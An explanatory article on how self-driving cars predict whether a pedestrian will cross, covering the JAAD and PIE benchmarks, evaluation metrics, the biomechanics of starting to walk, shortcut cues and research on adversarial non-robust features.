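# Learned visual cues for predicting whether a pedestrian will step into the road

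## How does a self-driving car predict that a pedestrian will cross?

Self-driving cars use trained models to estimate, from a short stretch of video or other sensor data, the probability that a particular pedestrian will cross the road in front of the car. This task is called crossing prediction. A trained model is a program with many adjustable values, which a training procedure tunes on recorded street scenes until the output matches what the recorded pedestrians went on to do. Engineers choose the data and the general layout of the model, but they do not have to specify which features of a person at the kerb should count. The model may therefore come to rely on a pattern that nobody specified and that people do not use, such as a particular combination of lean, foot angle and head turn. How likely that is, and how much it would matter, depends partly on the training data and on where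 the car's software uses the prediction.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

A self-driving car approaches a woman standing at the kerb. The car, which carries the sensors and makes the prediction, is called the ego vehicle. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the traditional design as having separate subsystems for perception, prediction, planning and control.

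Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the street many times a second. A detector finds the pedestrian in each camera image and marks their position with a bounding box. A tracker links these boxes, thirty a second, so that later stages can follow the same person over time. The box's changing position and size show how the pedestrian moves relative to the car, but not how much of that movement is the pedestrian's own, because the box grows whether the person walks towards the car or the car drives towards them.

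A pose estimator then locates her joints, or keypoints, in each image. In *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos used OpenPose, which returns 18 joints. With two coordinates per joint, her pose in one frame becomes a list of 36 numbers.

All of this goes to the predictor. *MTF-Net* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent one with four inputs: the box's coordinates, the keypoints, a crop of the image one and a half times the size of the box, and a map of the whole scene that gives depth and labels each region as road, vehicle and so on. Recurrent networks process the frames in order, compressing the inputs into running summaries. An attention step gives some frames more weight than others, and a last layer merges the summaries into one number between 0 and 1. The planner can combine that number with a forecast of the woman's path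 to decide whether the car keeps its speed, slows or stops. The controller carries out the decision through the brakes and steering.

End-to-end systems train this chain as a whole, using errors in the final driving to adjust every earlier stage, including the layers that process the image of the woman. In a modular pipeline, a detector can score well on detection while discarding detail that the planner needs. Early end-to-end systems mapped raw sensor data straight to driving actions. Later ones, which *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) groups as "modular end-to-end", keep perception, prediction and planning as recognisable parts but train them under a shared objective.

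The difference matters in practice to someone looking for learned cues, because a modular pipeline computes the probability that a pedestrian will cross, which an engineer can log and compare with what the pedestrian did. A network that maps pixels directly to steering and braking may slow the car without computing any such probability.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, passes both labelled objects and unlabelled data between the stages of its system. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and outputs objects, semantics and "rich embeddings", which are lists of numbers with no meaning assigned in advance. A second, slower component, a vision-language model, handles scenes that need more reasoning. The fast component exists for cases such as an object appearing from behind a parked car, as Waymo's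 co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a further network that takes the output of both components and produces driving actions and predictions of what other road users will do. The later stages can therefore receive information about the woman at the kerb both as a labelled object with a position and as part of an embedding, which could carry details of her posture that no engineer named.

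### The task in exact terms

Researchers mostly study the prediction step on its own, and most of them follow the protocol that Kotseruba and colleagues set out in their benchmark. The model receives 16 consecutive frames of video at 30 frames per second, or 0.53 seconds. The last of those frames falls between 30 and 60 frames, one to two seconds, before an event. For a pedestrian who crosses, the event is the moment she starts to cross. For one who does not, it is the last frame in which she is visible. Writing $X$ for the observed frames and $y$ for the outcome (1 for crossing, 0 for not crossing), the model outputs

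$$\hat{y} = P(y = 1 \mid X).$$

The gap is one to two seconds because the car needs time for an emergency manoeuvre, but people in city streets are too unpredictable for a much longer gap to be practical. On one of the two standard datasets, accuracy drops by up to 20% as the gap widens from one second to two.

Before the benchmark, papers were hard to compare. Observation windows ran from a single frame to ten seconds, and some researchers inflated their scores by including frames in which the pedestrian was already crossing, which most models classify easily. *TrajFusionNet+* (September 2026) still uses the benchmark's 16 frames and the same gap.

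The label records what the pedestrian did, which may differ from what she wanted to do. Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) distinguish intention (she wants to cross), action (she crosses in front of the car) and risk (her crossing puts her in the car's way) in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*. They found that the terms "intention prediction" and "action prediction" are about equally common in papers and that, with few exceptions, both refer to action. "Crossing prediction" also refers to action here.

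### Counting the errors

Suppose a model estimates the probability of crossing for each of 1,000 pedestrians, 280 of whom cross, and the car predicts a crossing when that probability is above 0.5. The counts below are invented for illustration.

| | Model predicts crossing | Model predicts no crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 210 (true positives) | 70 (false negatives, or missed crossings) |
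| Pedestrian does not cross | 90 (false positives, or false alarms) | 630 (true negatives) |

The model is right 84% of the time. That sounds better than it is, because a model that always answered "no crossing" would be right 72% of the time. Researchers therefore also report precision, the share of predicted crossings that happen (210 of 300, or 0.70), and recall, the share of actual crossings that the model catches (210 of 280, or 0.75). F1 combines them:

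$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.72.$$

F1 weights a missed crossing and a false alarm equally, although a missed crossing can kill somebody and a false alarm usually causes a needless stop.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to, say, 0.3 changes all of these figures, but AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random crossing case above a random non-crossing case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 280 × 720 = 201,600 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.86 would mean the model ranks about 173,000 of them correctly.

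AUC does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Halving every probability the model outputs does not change the ranking, so the AUC stays the same. But a pedestrian with an 80% chance of crossing would now get 40%, and a car that brakes only above 50% would not brake.

### JAAD and PIE

Most published results rest on two datasets from York University in Toronto.

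The JAAD dataset, introduced by Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos in *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (2016), contains 346 clips of 5 to 15 seconds, cut from about 240 hours of driving filmed from behind the windscreens of two cars. Most clips come from Kremenchuk in Ukraine, and the rest from North York in Canada, New York, Hamburg and Lviv. The paper's clip counts by place are not exact, since they add up to 357 rather than 346. *Are They Going to Cross?*, a later paper by Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, gives 60 clips from North America and 286 from Europe. The weather ranges from clear sky to heavy snow, and only a few clips were filmed at night.

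York University's *Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD) Dataset* page reports 2,786 pedestrians in the dataset. Only the 686 who interacted with the driver or needed the driver's attention have behaviour labels such as "walking" or "looking". The other 2,100 are bystanders. Researchers use either the labelled pedestrians alone (JAAD-beh) or all of them (JAAD-all), and this choice changes the prediction problem considerably.

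PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) is a larger and more uniform dataset. For *PIE*, Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) recorded over six hours of continuous driving in downtown Toronto, by day and in sunny or overcast weather, and logged the car's exact speed, heading and position. All 1,842 pedestrians in the dataset were close enough to the road to interact with the car. Human raters watched a short clip of each pedestrian and judged whether that person wanted to cross. According to the paper, 512 people crossed in front of the car, 898 wanted to cross but did not, and 430 did not want to cross. York University's *Pedestrian Intention Estimation (PIE) Dataset* page gives slightly different figures, including 519 people who crossed.

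| Dataset | Pedestrians | Cross | Share who cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD-beh | 686 | 495 | 72% |
| JAAD-all | 2,786 | 495 | 18% |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 28% |

These shares affect how a score should be read. In the benchmark of Kotseruba and colleagues, a video network called C3D reached an F1 of 0.75 on JAAD-beh, but its AUC was 0.51, which means it ranked pedestrians about as well as chance. Its F1 was high because it predicted crossing for most people, and most people in JAAD-beh do cross.

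Rahman and colleagues later reported an AUC of 0.95 on PIE, compared with the 0.86 that Kotseruba and colleagues measured for their own model, PCPA. It is hard to tell how much of that gap is real progress, because Rahman and colleagues describe different observation windows (10 or 15 frames) and horizons of up to four seconds. They also list PCPA at 0.83 and say PIE has about 160,000 bounding boxes, while York University reports 738,970.

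In JAAD a person was driving, and annotators labelled whether that driver was moving fast or slowly, speeding up or slowing down. The PIE paper also refers to pedestrians interacting with "the driver". The recordings therefore show drivers and pedestrians reacting to each other. A pedestrian may step out because the car has slowed, and the car may have slowed because the driver expected her to step out. A crossing predictor that uses the car's speed may thus be relying partly on the driver's own judgement.

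### Designed cues and learned cues

Early crossing predictors used designed cues, which are patterns that engineers chose and gave to the model or wrote into a rule. Researchers computed pose, heading or optical flow (the apparent motion of pixels between frames) and passed them to simple classifiers, according to *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026).

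For the first JAAD predictor, Rasouli and colleagues trained networks to recognise whether a pedestrian was walking or standing and whether she was looking at the traffic, then used those two cues to predict crossing. They report an accuracy of about 39%, which rose to about 63% when they added features of the street such as its width and any marked crossing. However, 234 of their 315 pedestrians crossed, so always predicting "will cross" would have been right 74% of the time. The results support their point that context helps, but provide little evidence that walking and looking are useful cues on their own.

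University of Michigan's *Teaching self-driving cars to predict pedestrian movement* (2019) describes a recurrent network designed around the rhythm of the gait, the mirror symmetry of the limbs and the effect of foot placement on stability. The engineers also ruled out physically impossible movements. Their training data came partly from a car parked at intersections in Ann Arbor. The network forecast where a person's body would be, with a median error of about 10 centimetres after one second. This is a different task from predicting whether someone will cross, though a good forecast of their next step can inform that prediction.

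Waymo's 2022 post *Utilizing key point and pose estimation for the task of autonomous driving* describes how the company uses designed cues. Its networks locate keypoints on the body in three dimensions, using lidar among other sensors, and these feed the models that predict behaviour. Head direction often indicates where a person plans to go, and body orientation shows which way they are already heading. Keypoints also help with people who are partly hidden, such as someone getting out of a car with only a leg or an arm visible. The system can also recognise behaviour directly from camera and lidar data, without keypoints. The post is a company's description of its own product and gives no measurements.

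A learned cue is a pattern in the sensor data that a trained model uses although no engineer specified it. A model can learn such cues even from inputs that engineers designed. If engineers supply the positions of 18 of a pedestrian's joints, for example, training still determines which combinations of positions, over which frames, raise the predicted probability of crossing. A model with access to raw image crops or embeddings can learn an even wider range of cues.

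What people can make of a learned cue varies, and three kinds are worth keeping apart.

- A *familiar* cue is one that people already use. A network trained on image crops might come to rely on a head turned towards traffic, without anyone having asked for it.
- A *teachable* cue is one that people do not use but understand once somebody shows it to them. A slight change in the angle of the back foot would qualify, if it turned out to predict crossing and if drivers could learn to spot it.
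- An *indescribable* cue is one that people cannot put into words even with examples in front of them. It might be a weak statistical relation among dozens of values, none of which means much alone.

The foot angle and the relation among dozens of values are illustrations. We would have to test real crossing predictors to know whether they use cues like these.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a learned cue that predicts well in the training data for a reason that will not hold in use. JAAD offers a likely example. When Kotseruba and colleagues added the 2,100 bystanders, moving from JAAD-beh to JAAD-all, C3D's accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.84 and its AUC from 0.51 to 0.81. But the share of crossing pedestrians that every compared model misclassified also rose, from 3% to 10%. Most of the improvement came from the bystanders, who were easy to identify because they were far from the road and moving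 alongside the traffic.

The bystanders were also farther from the camera, at an average distance of 20 to 45 metres, compared with 6 to 20 metres for pedestrians with behaviour labels, according to Rasouli and colleagues. A model could therefore do well on JAAD-all by treating a small bounding box as a sign that a person will not cross. The benchmark results are consistent with models using this rule but do not isolate its effect. It would be a bad rule for driving, because a person who steps out 30 metres ahead also has a small box, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in just over two seconds, which is about the task's prediction horizon.

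Small boxes are easy to explain once somebody points them out. Familiar cues can be shortcuts too. Most people would expect someone who stands at the kerb facing the road to cross, and on streets without bus stops they would often be right. Near a bus stop, the same posture may only mean that the person is waiting, and bus stops also confused some of the human raters in PIE. Other shortcuts may be impossible for a viewer to describe. JAAD's clips come from several cameras, and the camera varied with the place. If people crossed more often in one camera's clips, some faint texture of its images would predict crossing in the training data but not on another car. A cue that viewers can't describe can also be reliable. If it reflects something that a body has to do before it can start walking, it should hold on any street and with any camera.

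## What does a body show before the first step?

A standing person's weight rests between her feet, and if she lifted one foot without preparing, she would topple towards that side, as *Anticipatory Postural Control of Stability during Gait Initiation Over Obstacles* points out. She first has to shift her weight towards the foot that stays down, using movements that physiologists call anticipatory postural adjustments. Much of this preparation happens under the soles of her shoes, where a car's camera cannot see it.

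### How a first step begins

Two points describe how the body prepares to step. The centre of mass is the average position of the body's weight, and the centre of pressure is the point under the feet where the ground's upward push acts. In quiet standing, the centre of mass lies almost directly above the centre of pressure. To start a step, the leg muscles move the centre of pressure backwards and towards the foot that is about to step. This tips the body forwards and towards the leg that will stay on the ground, much as a broom balanced on a palm falls forwards when the hand moves back. The stepping leg therefore carries extra weight for a moment, then loses it before it lifts.

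Honeine, Schieppati and colleagues (2016), in *The Neuro-Mechanical Processes That Underlie Goal-Directed Medio-Lateral APA during Gait Initiation*, timed this in 14 healthy adults, who stood on force plates and set off whenever they liked. With the feet 30 centimetres apart, the averages were roughly these:

| Time from heel-off | What happens |
|---|---|
| −0.80 s | Calf muscles relax and shin muscles tighten in both legs |
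| −0.77 s | The pressure under the feet starts to shift |
| −0.77 s to 0 | The knee of the standing leg moves forward and bends, and the body starts to drift forward |
| 0 | The stepping heel rises; the body is moving forward at 0.12 m/s |
| +0.63 s | The stepping foot lands; the body is moving at 0.80 m/s |

Preparation before heel-off can take more or less than three quarters of a second. Santos-Dias, de Freitas and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of first-step constraints on multi-muscle synergies and early postural adjustments*, cite a range of 0.5 to 1 second from earlier work. People in a hurry seem to take less. Cohen, Nutt and Horak (2017), in *Recovery from Multiple APAs Delays Gait Initiation in Parkinson's Disease*, asked 12 healthy older adults to step as quickly as possible when a light came on, and measured about 0.45 seconds of preparation. Part of the difference arises because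 Cohen and colleagues start timing only when the difference in load between the feet has grown by 5% of body weight, while Honeine and colleagues start at the first detectable shift. Still, pedestrians who dash into the road probably give the least warning, and they are the ones a car most needs to predict.

Stepping off a kerb involves a small drop. Santos-Dias and colleagues had 16 young adults step up or down 17 centimetres, or onto a level surface. Preparation began earlier before a step down than before a step up, and the pressure under their feet moved less. Level steps did not differ significantly from either. Since most kerbs are lower than 17 centimetres, we expect people stepping off one to prepare at about the usual time, perhaps with slightly smaller movements.

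### What a camera could see of it

A force plate measures the pressure shift directly, while a camera can record only the forward lean, bending knee and finally rising heel that the shift produces.

The lean is small. Quintero, Parra and colleagues (2018) used motion-capture recordings of 31 people in *Pedestrian Path, Pose and Intention Prediction through Gaussian Process Dynamical Models*. In the second before the first knee movement, people moved 41 millimetres on average. Individuals varied a great deal (the standard deviation was 68 millimetres), and some may only just have stopped walking. The speeds that Honeine and colleagues measured give a similar distance, since a body that accelerates steadily from rest to 0.12 m/s over 0.77 seconds travels 46 millimetres.

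Suppose a camera spreads 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree field of view. Its focal length in pixels is $f = 960/\tan 30^\circ \approx 1{,}663$, and a movement of $d$ metres across the line of sight, at a distance of $D$ metres, covers

$$n = \frac{f\,d}{D}$$

pixels. The whole 41-millimetre lean then covers about 7 pixels at 10 metres, 3.4 at 20 metres and 1.7 at 40 metres. For comparison, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 140 pixels high at 20 metres. A camera with a 15-degree field of view would show the lean about four times as large, but it would see much less of the street.

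A pedestrian who faces the road stands side-on to an approaching car, so her forward lean and bending knee move across the car camera's image. Her shift of weight from one leg to the other hardly shows because it runs along the camera's line of sight.

The car's own motion shifts the pedestrian in the image much more than any of these movements do. At 50 km/h, a pedestrian who is 30 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side moves about 50 pixels outwards in the image within half a second. Software has to remove that shift accurately before it can detect two or three pixels of lean.

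Clothing makes these movements harder to see, but we can only guess by how much, because Honeine et al. and Quintero et al. both used recordings of markers attached to the body. Trousers should leave the bending knee visible. A long coat would hide the knee, but its outline should still show the trunk leaning.

Unlike a person looking at a still picture, a network can combine the 15 frames in half a second of video to detect a steady drift that is smaller than the jitter in any single frame. A network could therefore plausibly detect the lean at 10 or 20 metres, but this looks doubtful at 40 metres with an ordinary wide-angle camera.

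### How well people predict a crossing

Schmidt and Färber (2009), in *Pedestrians at the kerb*, showed people videos of natural traffic scenes and asked whether the pedestrian would cross in the next moment. Some versions masked either the traffic, the feet, the heads, or everything except the pedestrian's position, according to University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Assistance Systems to Recognize the Behavioral Intention of other Road Users*. Only masking everything except the position raised the error rate.

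Viewers therefore got information from the scene that the pedestrian's path alone does not contain, but it is harder to tell what that information was. With the heads masked, viewers could still see the legs and trunk, and with the feet masked, they could still see the head. Masking a cue they normally use could leave their scores unchanged if another visible cue gave the same information. Masking several cues at once, in different combinations, would distinguish cues that viewers do not need from cues that others can replace.

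Early comparisons between people and machines concern pedestrians stopping rather than starting. In *Will the pedestrian cross? Probabilistic path prediction based on learned motion features* (2011), Keller and colleagues compared how well human observers and a vehicle-based system could tell whether a pedestrian was walking on or stopping. The humans did best, followed by the system, which used optical flow, and then a Kalman filter, a standard method for extrapolating a path from measured positions. We can infer little about current networks from this fifteen-year-old ranking.

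Keller and Gavrila (2014), in *Will the Pedestrian Cross? A Study on Pedestrian Path Prediction*, studied pedestrians who walk up to the kerb and either stop or carry on. Four prediction methods performed about equally well while people kept walking. Around a stop, the two methods with optical-flow features and more flexible models of motion predicted the pedestrian's position 10 to 50 centimetres more accurately, at horizons of up to 0.77 seconds. This fits the masking result, since movement within the body's outline seems to add information beyond position. The preparation described above does not apply to a person who walks straight into the road, because she never makes a standing start. A predictor has to use other cues, such as whether her steps are getting shorter.

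The human judgements in PIE concern what pedestrians wanted to do, which is a poor predictor of what they did. Rasouli and colleagues counted 1,410 pedestrians who either crossed or wanted to, of whom 512 (36%) crossed in front of the car. A rater who answers "wants to cross" is correct about a pedestrian who wants to cross but lets the car go first, so the 36% is not a measure of rater error. However, a car that brakes for that pedestrian brakes unnecessarily.

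### When machines notice that walking has begun

Detection times depend on when walking is considered to begin. Many studies count from heel-off. In *A Novel Viewpoint on the Anticipatory Postural Adjustments During Gait Initiation*, Farinelli, Bolzoni and colleagues (2021) argue that walking begins with the backward shift of pressure, because people intend to move their body rather than lift their foot. By Honeine and colleagues' timings, this shift comes about three quarters of a second before heel-off, so a detector could predict heel-off in advance and still be late by the pressure-shift definition.

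Quintero and colleagues start timing when a person first moves the knee of the stepping leg, which is probably close to heel-off. In Honeine and colleagues' recordings, this knee stays mostly still early in the preparation, and the time from first knee movement to landing (0.69 seconds on average) is close to the 0.63 seconds they measured from heel-off.

Quintero and colleagues used a detector that compares each new pose, and each joint's movement since the previous frame, with recorded examples of standing, starting, walking and stopping. It allows only possible sequences of activities, so it cannot switch directly from "walking" to "starting". It reports a change only after six frames in a row give the same result, which takes 50 milliseconds at 120 frames per second. The detector recognised the start of walking within 125 milliseconds of the first knee movement with 80% accuracy, and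 stops 58 milliseconds before the person stood still with 70% accuracy.

Using 11 joints from the shoulders and legs, the detector classified 95.1% of poses correctly, compared with 90.7% using all 41 markers. The arms apparently added more noise than information. The detector also labelled 1,396 of about 74,000 standing poses as "starting". That is under 2%, but the six-frame rule matters because 120 poses arrive every second. Many of these errors probably occurred close to real starts and stops, where the poses look alike.

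All these results came from clean laboratory data. Quintero and colleagues also tried one sequence from a stereo camera, in which a pedestrian stopped at a zebra crossing and then walked on. The detector correctly classified him as standing at the kerb but did not detect him stopping. Other researchers have used silhouettes, which are easier to extract from traffic video than exact joint positions. *Stereo-Vision-Based Pedestrian's Intention Detection in a Moving Vehicle* (Köhler, Goldhammer and colleagues, 2015) uses them to detect, from a moving vehicle, when a pedestrian starts, stops or turns towards the road. Quintero and colleagues describe their detector's delay as similar to that of earlier detectors based on motion features.

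If the first knee movement occurs near heel-off, their detector responds about 0.9 seconds after the pressure starts to shift. A network that detected the preparation instead of the step could respond at most that much earlier.

The standard crossing benchmark gives a network little chance to learn how a person prepares to step, because its clips end one to two seconds before the crossing starts. If annotators mark the start when the heel rises, a clip normally ends before the preparation begins. If they mark it when the foot lands in the road, the preparation begins about 1.4 seconds before the mark, and the clips that end latest contain its first 0.4 seconds, when the body has barely moved. A model can therefore score well on JAAD or PIE without having seen a usable example of this preparation.

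PIP-Net, a model from the University of Leeds and University College London, could under certain conditions predict up to four seconds ahead whether a pedestrian wanted to cross, according to the German public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk. No part of the preparation for a step begins that early, so a forecast that far ahead has to rely on other cues. These may include the person's approach to the kerb, where she is looking, the layout of the street or the speed of the car.

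### What half a second is worth

A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. Braking at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs

$$\frac{v_0^2}{2a} = \frac{13.9^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 13.8 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Suppose the pedestrian is 17 metres ahead when the first usable sign appears. If the car brakes after a delay of $t$ seconds and cannot stop in time, it reaches her at a speed of

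$$v = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2a\,(17 - v_0 t)}.$$

| Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Stops 3.2 m short |
| 0.125 s | Stops 1.5 m short |
| 0.25 s | Impact at 7 km/h |
| 0.5 s | Impact at 26 km/h |
| 0.75 s | Impact at 36 km/h |
| 1 s | Impact at 44 km/h |

The first 0.23 seconds of delay cost only spare distance. After that the impact speed climbs steeply, because the car spends the lost time at full speed and the missing metres come from the end of the braking, where each metre takes off the most speed. (The calculation ignores the time that the brakes need to build up pressure, which would make every row worse.)

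Getting that half second from the preparation would be difficult. To beat a detector that responds 125 milliseconds after heel-off by half a second, a network would have to respond about 0.38 seconds before heel-off. If the body accelerates steadily, it has moved only 1.2 centimetres by then, which is about one pixel at 17 metres with the camera described above. The bending knee may add a little visible movement, and a camera with a narrower view would help. A gain of 0.2 or 0.3 seconds looks more realistic and, judging by the table, could still matter a lot.

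The example also assumes that the pedestrian is in the car's way when it arrives, which she may not be. With the half-second delay, the car reaches her 1.45 seconds after the first sign, about one second after her heel rises. In the recordings that Quintero and colleagues used, people had moved an average of only 47 centimetres one second after the first knee movement, so a car passing a metre from the kerb might miss her. Early warning of a standing start is therefore most useful on narrow streets, where cars pass close to the pavement, and for people who set off fast.

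### Deciding to cross and preparing to step

A person can decide to cross long before her body prepares for it, and may stand still at the kerb while she waits for a gap. Her decision depends partly on the traffic, which a predictor can measure without using cues from her body. In another experiment, Schmidt and Färber asked participants to choose, on a signal, whether to cross in front of a car or behind it. They judged by the car's distance rather than by how long it would take to arrive. People who judge this way will accept the same distance from a faster car, although it leaves them less time to cross.

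People also prepare for steps they do not take. In *Motor inhibition during voluntary gait initiation in young and older adults*, Kwag, Komnik and colleagues (2024) had 24 young and 55 older adults stand in front of a virtual traffic light and start walking quickly when it turned green. In a quarter of the trials it then turned red, and they had to stay where they were. The young adults stayed in place in 29% of the usable trials and the older adults in 19%.

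People mostly managed to stay put when the red light appeared before their centre of pressure had started to shift, or very soon afterwards. Among the later red lights, a delay of 149 milliseconds from the start of the shift best separated success from failure. This suggests that a quick start soon becomes hard to call off, which makes the preparation more promising as a cue. But the people who stayed put had also briefly prepared to walk, moving their centre of pressure back by about 5 centimetres, compared with about 8.5 in a normal start.

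The participants had also been waiting for permission to go, and Kwag and colleagues had told them to be quick. People at a real kerb shift from foot to foot because they are tired, or turn to talk to somebody. We can't judge how well a weight shift predicts a step without knowing how often such movements lead to one, and experiments in which almost every participant is about to walk can't measure that. Even a weight shift made in preparation for a step can mislead. When Cohen and colleagues did not tell people in advance which foot to use, about 20% of the trials contained more than one weight shift, and the first was usually in the wrong direction. When people knew which foot to use, about 5% of the trials contained more than one.

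Researchers at Paderborn University are recording pedestrians' decisions and movements together, according to Deutschlandfunk. Participants stand on a former barracks site and decide whether they can still cross in front of an approaching car. Cameras record where they look, a portable electroencephalography (EEG) system measures electrical activity in the brain, and motion capture records their joint positions. Mohammad Sadiq, who works on the project, told the broadcaster that a person standing at the roadside provides little movement data, so the system has to recognise subtle signs before she sets off. Deutschlandfunk reports no results. Cars won't be able to read a pedestrian's EEG, but in an experiment it may help to show when she made her decision. Researchers could then check whether anything visible changed at that moment, or only once she began to shift her weight.

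## Can a network find a cue that people do not use?

In principle it can, and two ordinary signs are enough to show how.

### Two signs that only work together

This example is invented. Half of the pedestrians at a kerb lean forward, and half turn their heads towards the traffic. The two signs are independent, so someone who leans is no more likely than anyone else to turn her head. Pedestrians who show exactly one sign step out 50% of the time, while those who show both or neither step out 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, these numbers step out:

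| | Head turned | Head not turned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans | 25 of 250 | 125 of 250 | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Does not lean | 125 of 250 | 25 of 250 | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Total | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

Someone who checks one sign at a time will find that 30% of pedestrians step out whether or not they lean. The head turn gives the same result, so she would reasonably discard both signs. Together, though, the signs separate people with a 50% chance of stepping out from people with a 10% chance. Ranking pedestrians by both signs gives an AUC of 0.74, while either sign alone gives 0.5.

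A model that only adds up weighted signs also fails here. Let $l$ be 1 if the person leans and 0 if not, and let $h$ be 1 if their head is turned and 0 if not. The model's score is $w_1 l + w_2 h + b$. The scores for "leans only" and "head turned only" add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the scores for "both" and "neither". The model therefore can't score both one-sign groups above both of the others.

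A network needs just one extra unit to get round this. The unit computes $\max(0,\ l + h - 1)$, which is 1 only when both signs are present, and then

$$P(\text{steps out}) = 0.1 + 0.4\,\big[\,l + h - 2\max(0,\ l + h - 1)\,\big]$$

gives the right probability for all four groups. Training favours this solution because it lowers the error. Log loss, a common measure of error for predicted probabilities, averages 0.61 for a model that gives everybody 30% and 0.51 for one that uses the formula. Nobody has to suggest the combination, since a network's units start with random weights and some of them already respond to mixtures of the two signs. Combinations of many signs are much harder to learn this way if no smaller part of the combination is informative.

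A person could also find the pair by testing every combination of two signs. But 20 candidate signs make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and at the usual 5% significance threshold about 10 useless pairs would look predictive by chance. A network faces the same problem on a larger scale. Sixteen frames of 18 keypoints contain 576 coordinates, which form about 166,000 pairs, and only 512 people in PIE cross in front of the car. Testing on new pedestrians exposes most of these chance patterns.

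The exact balance is the least realistic part of the example. If 60% of people leaned instead of half, 26% of those with their heads turned would step out, compared with 34% of the rest, and checking head turning alone would show a difference. Useful combinations in real data will often produce similar differences in single signs. Anyone can also understand the cue after seeing the table, so the example doesn't show that networks find cues people can't describe.

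### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Research on adversarial examples provides evidence that networks use patterns people can't see. These are images altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, but a network misclassifies them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such alterations work because networks rely on faint patterns that predict the right answer in ordinary images.

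They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. The correct answer $y$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho,$$

which means that its value tends to have the same sign as the correct answer. It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some $\gamma > 0$, if this still holds when an adversary may alter each input:

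$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted alterations, and the infimum corresponds to the most damaging alteration of each input. A *useful, non-robust feature* satisfies the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

In the invented example, let $y$ be $+1$ for people who step out. The lean and the head turn each have a usefulness of 0. A feature that is $+1$ when exactly one of these signs is present and $-1$ otherwise has a usefulness of 0.4. Whether this feature is robust depends on which alterations we choose to include in $\Delta$. At 20 metres the lean covers only a few pixels. If the permitted alterations can flip the measured lean, an adversary can make the feature wrong every time, and the second expression falls to $-1$. If they are too small to flip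 either sign, it stays at 0.4.

To test whether non-robust features carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the result and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

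| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. In the last row, every dog might be relabelled "cat", so the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer. The network still did far better than chance, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

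One objection is that the new labels came from a network trained on correct labels, so the second network may have picked up some of what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this, but replied that the information could only have passed through the non-robust features. That seems right to us. However the information got there, the second network used it to classify unaltered photographs.

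These experiments used still photographs of objects and animals. They make it plausible that a crossing predictor given image crops uses patterns that people can't see, but they didn't test whether any predictor does.

### Real patterns or artefacts of processing?

A pattern can predict well without being a property of the thing in the picture. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that non-robust features may be artefacts rather than noise or real patterns in the data. An artefact is a systematic, reproducible pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world.

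The pitch of a train's horn drops as the train passes. Someone who understands the Doppler effect can use the shift to work out the train's speed, while a naive listener may think the horn has changed its note. Buckner's second example is the Gibbs phenomenon. When engineers add up smooth waves to approximate a signal with a sudden jump, the sum overshoots next to the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot shows where the jump is but gives a false value for the signal there, so it could help someone timing a heartbeat but badly mislead someone who needs the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker.

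A crossing predictor could also pick up artefacts. In a hypothetical case, the software that draws bounding boxes makes the box slightly wider whenever a knee starts to bend, and the predictor might learn that a widening box means a step is coming. This would work well on any street until engineers replaced the software, because the widening is partly a product of it.

Buckner warns against dismissing every strange feature as an artefact. Many animals, and some humans, have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. To tell real patterns from artefacts, he recommends classifying non-robust features by type and finding out which network designs produce each type. He also recommends triangulation, which means applying several different learning methods to the same data and trusting a feature more if it keeps appearing.

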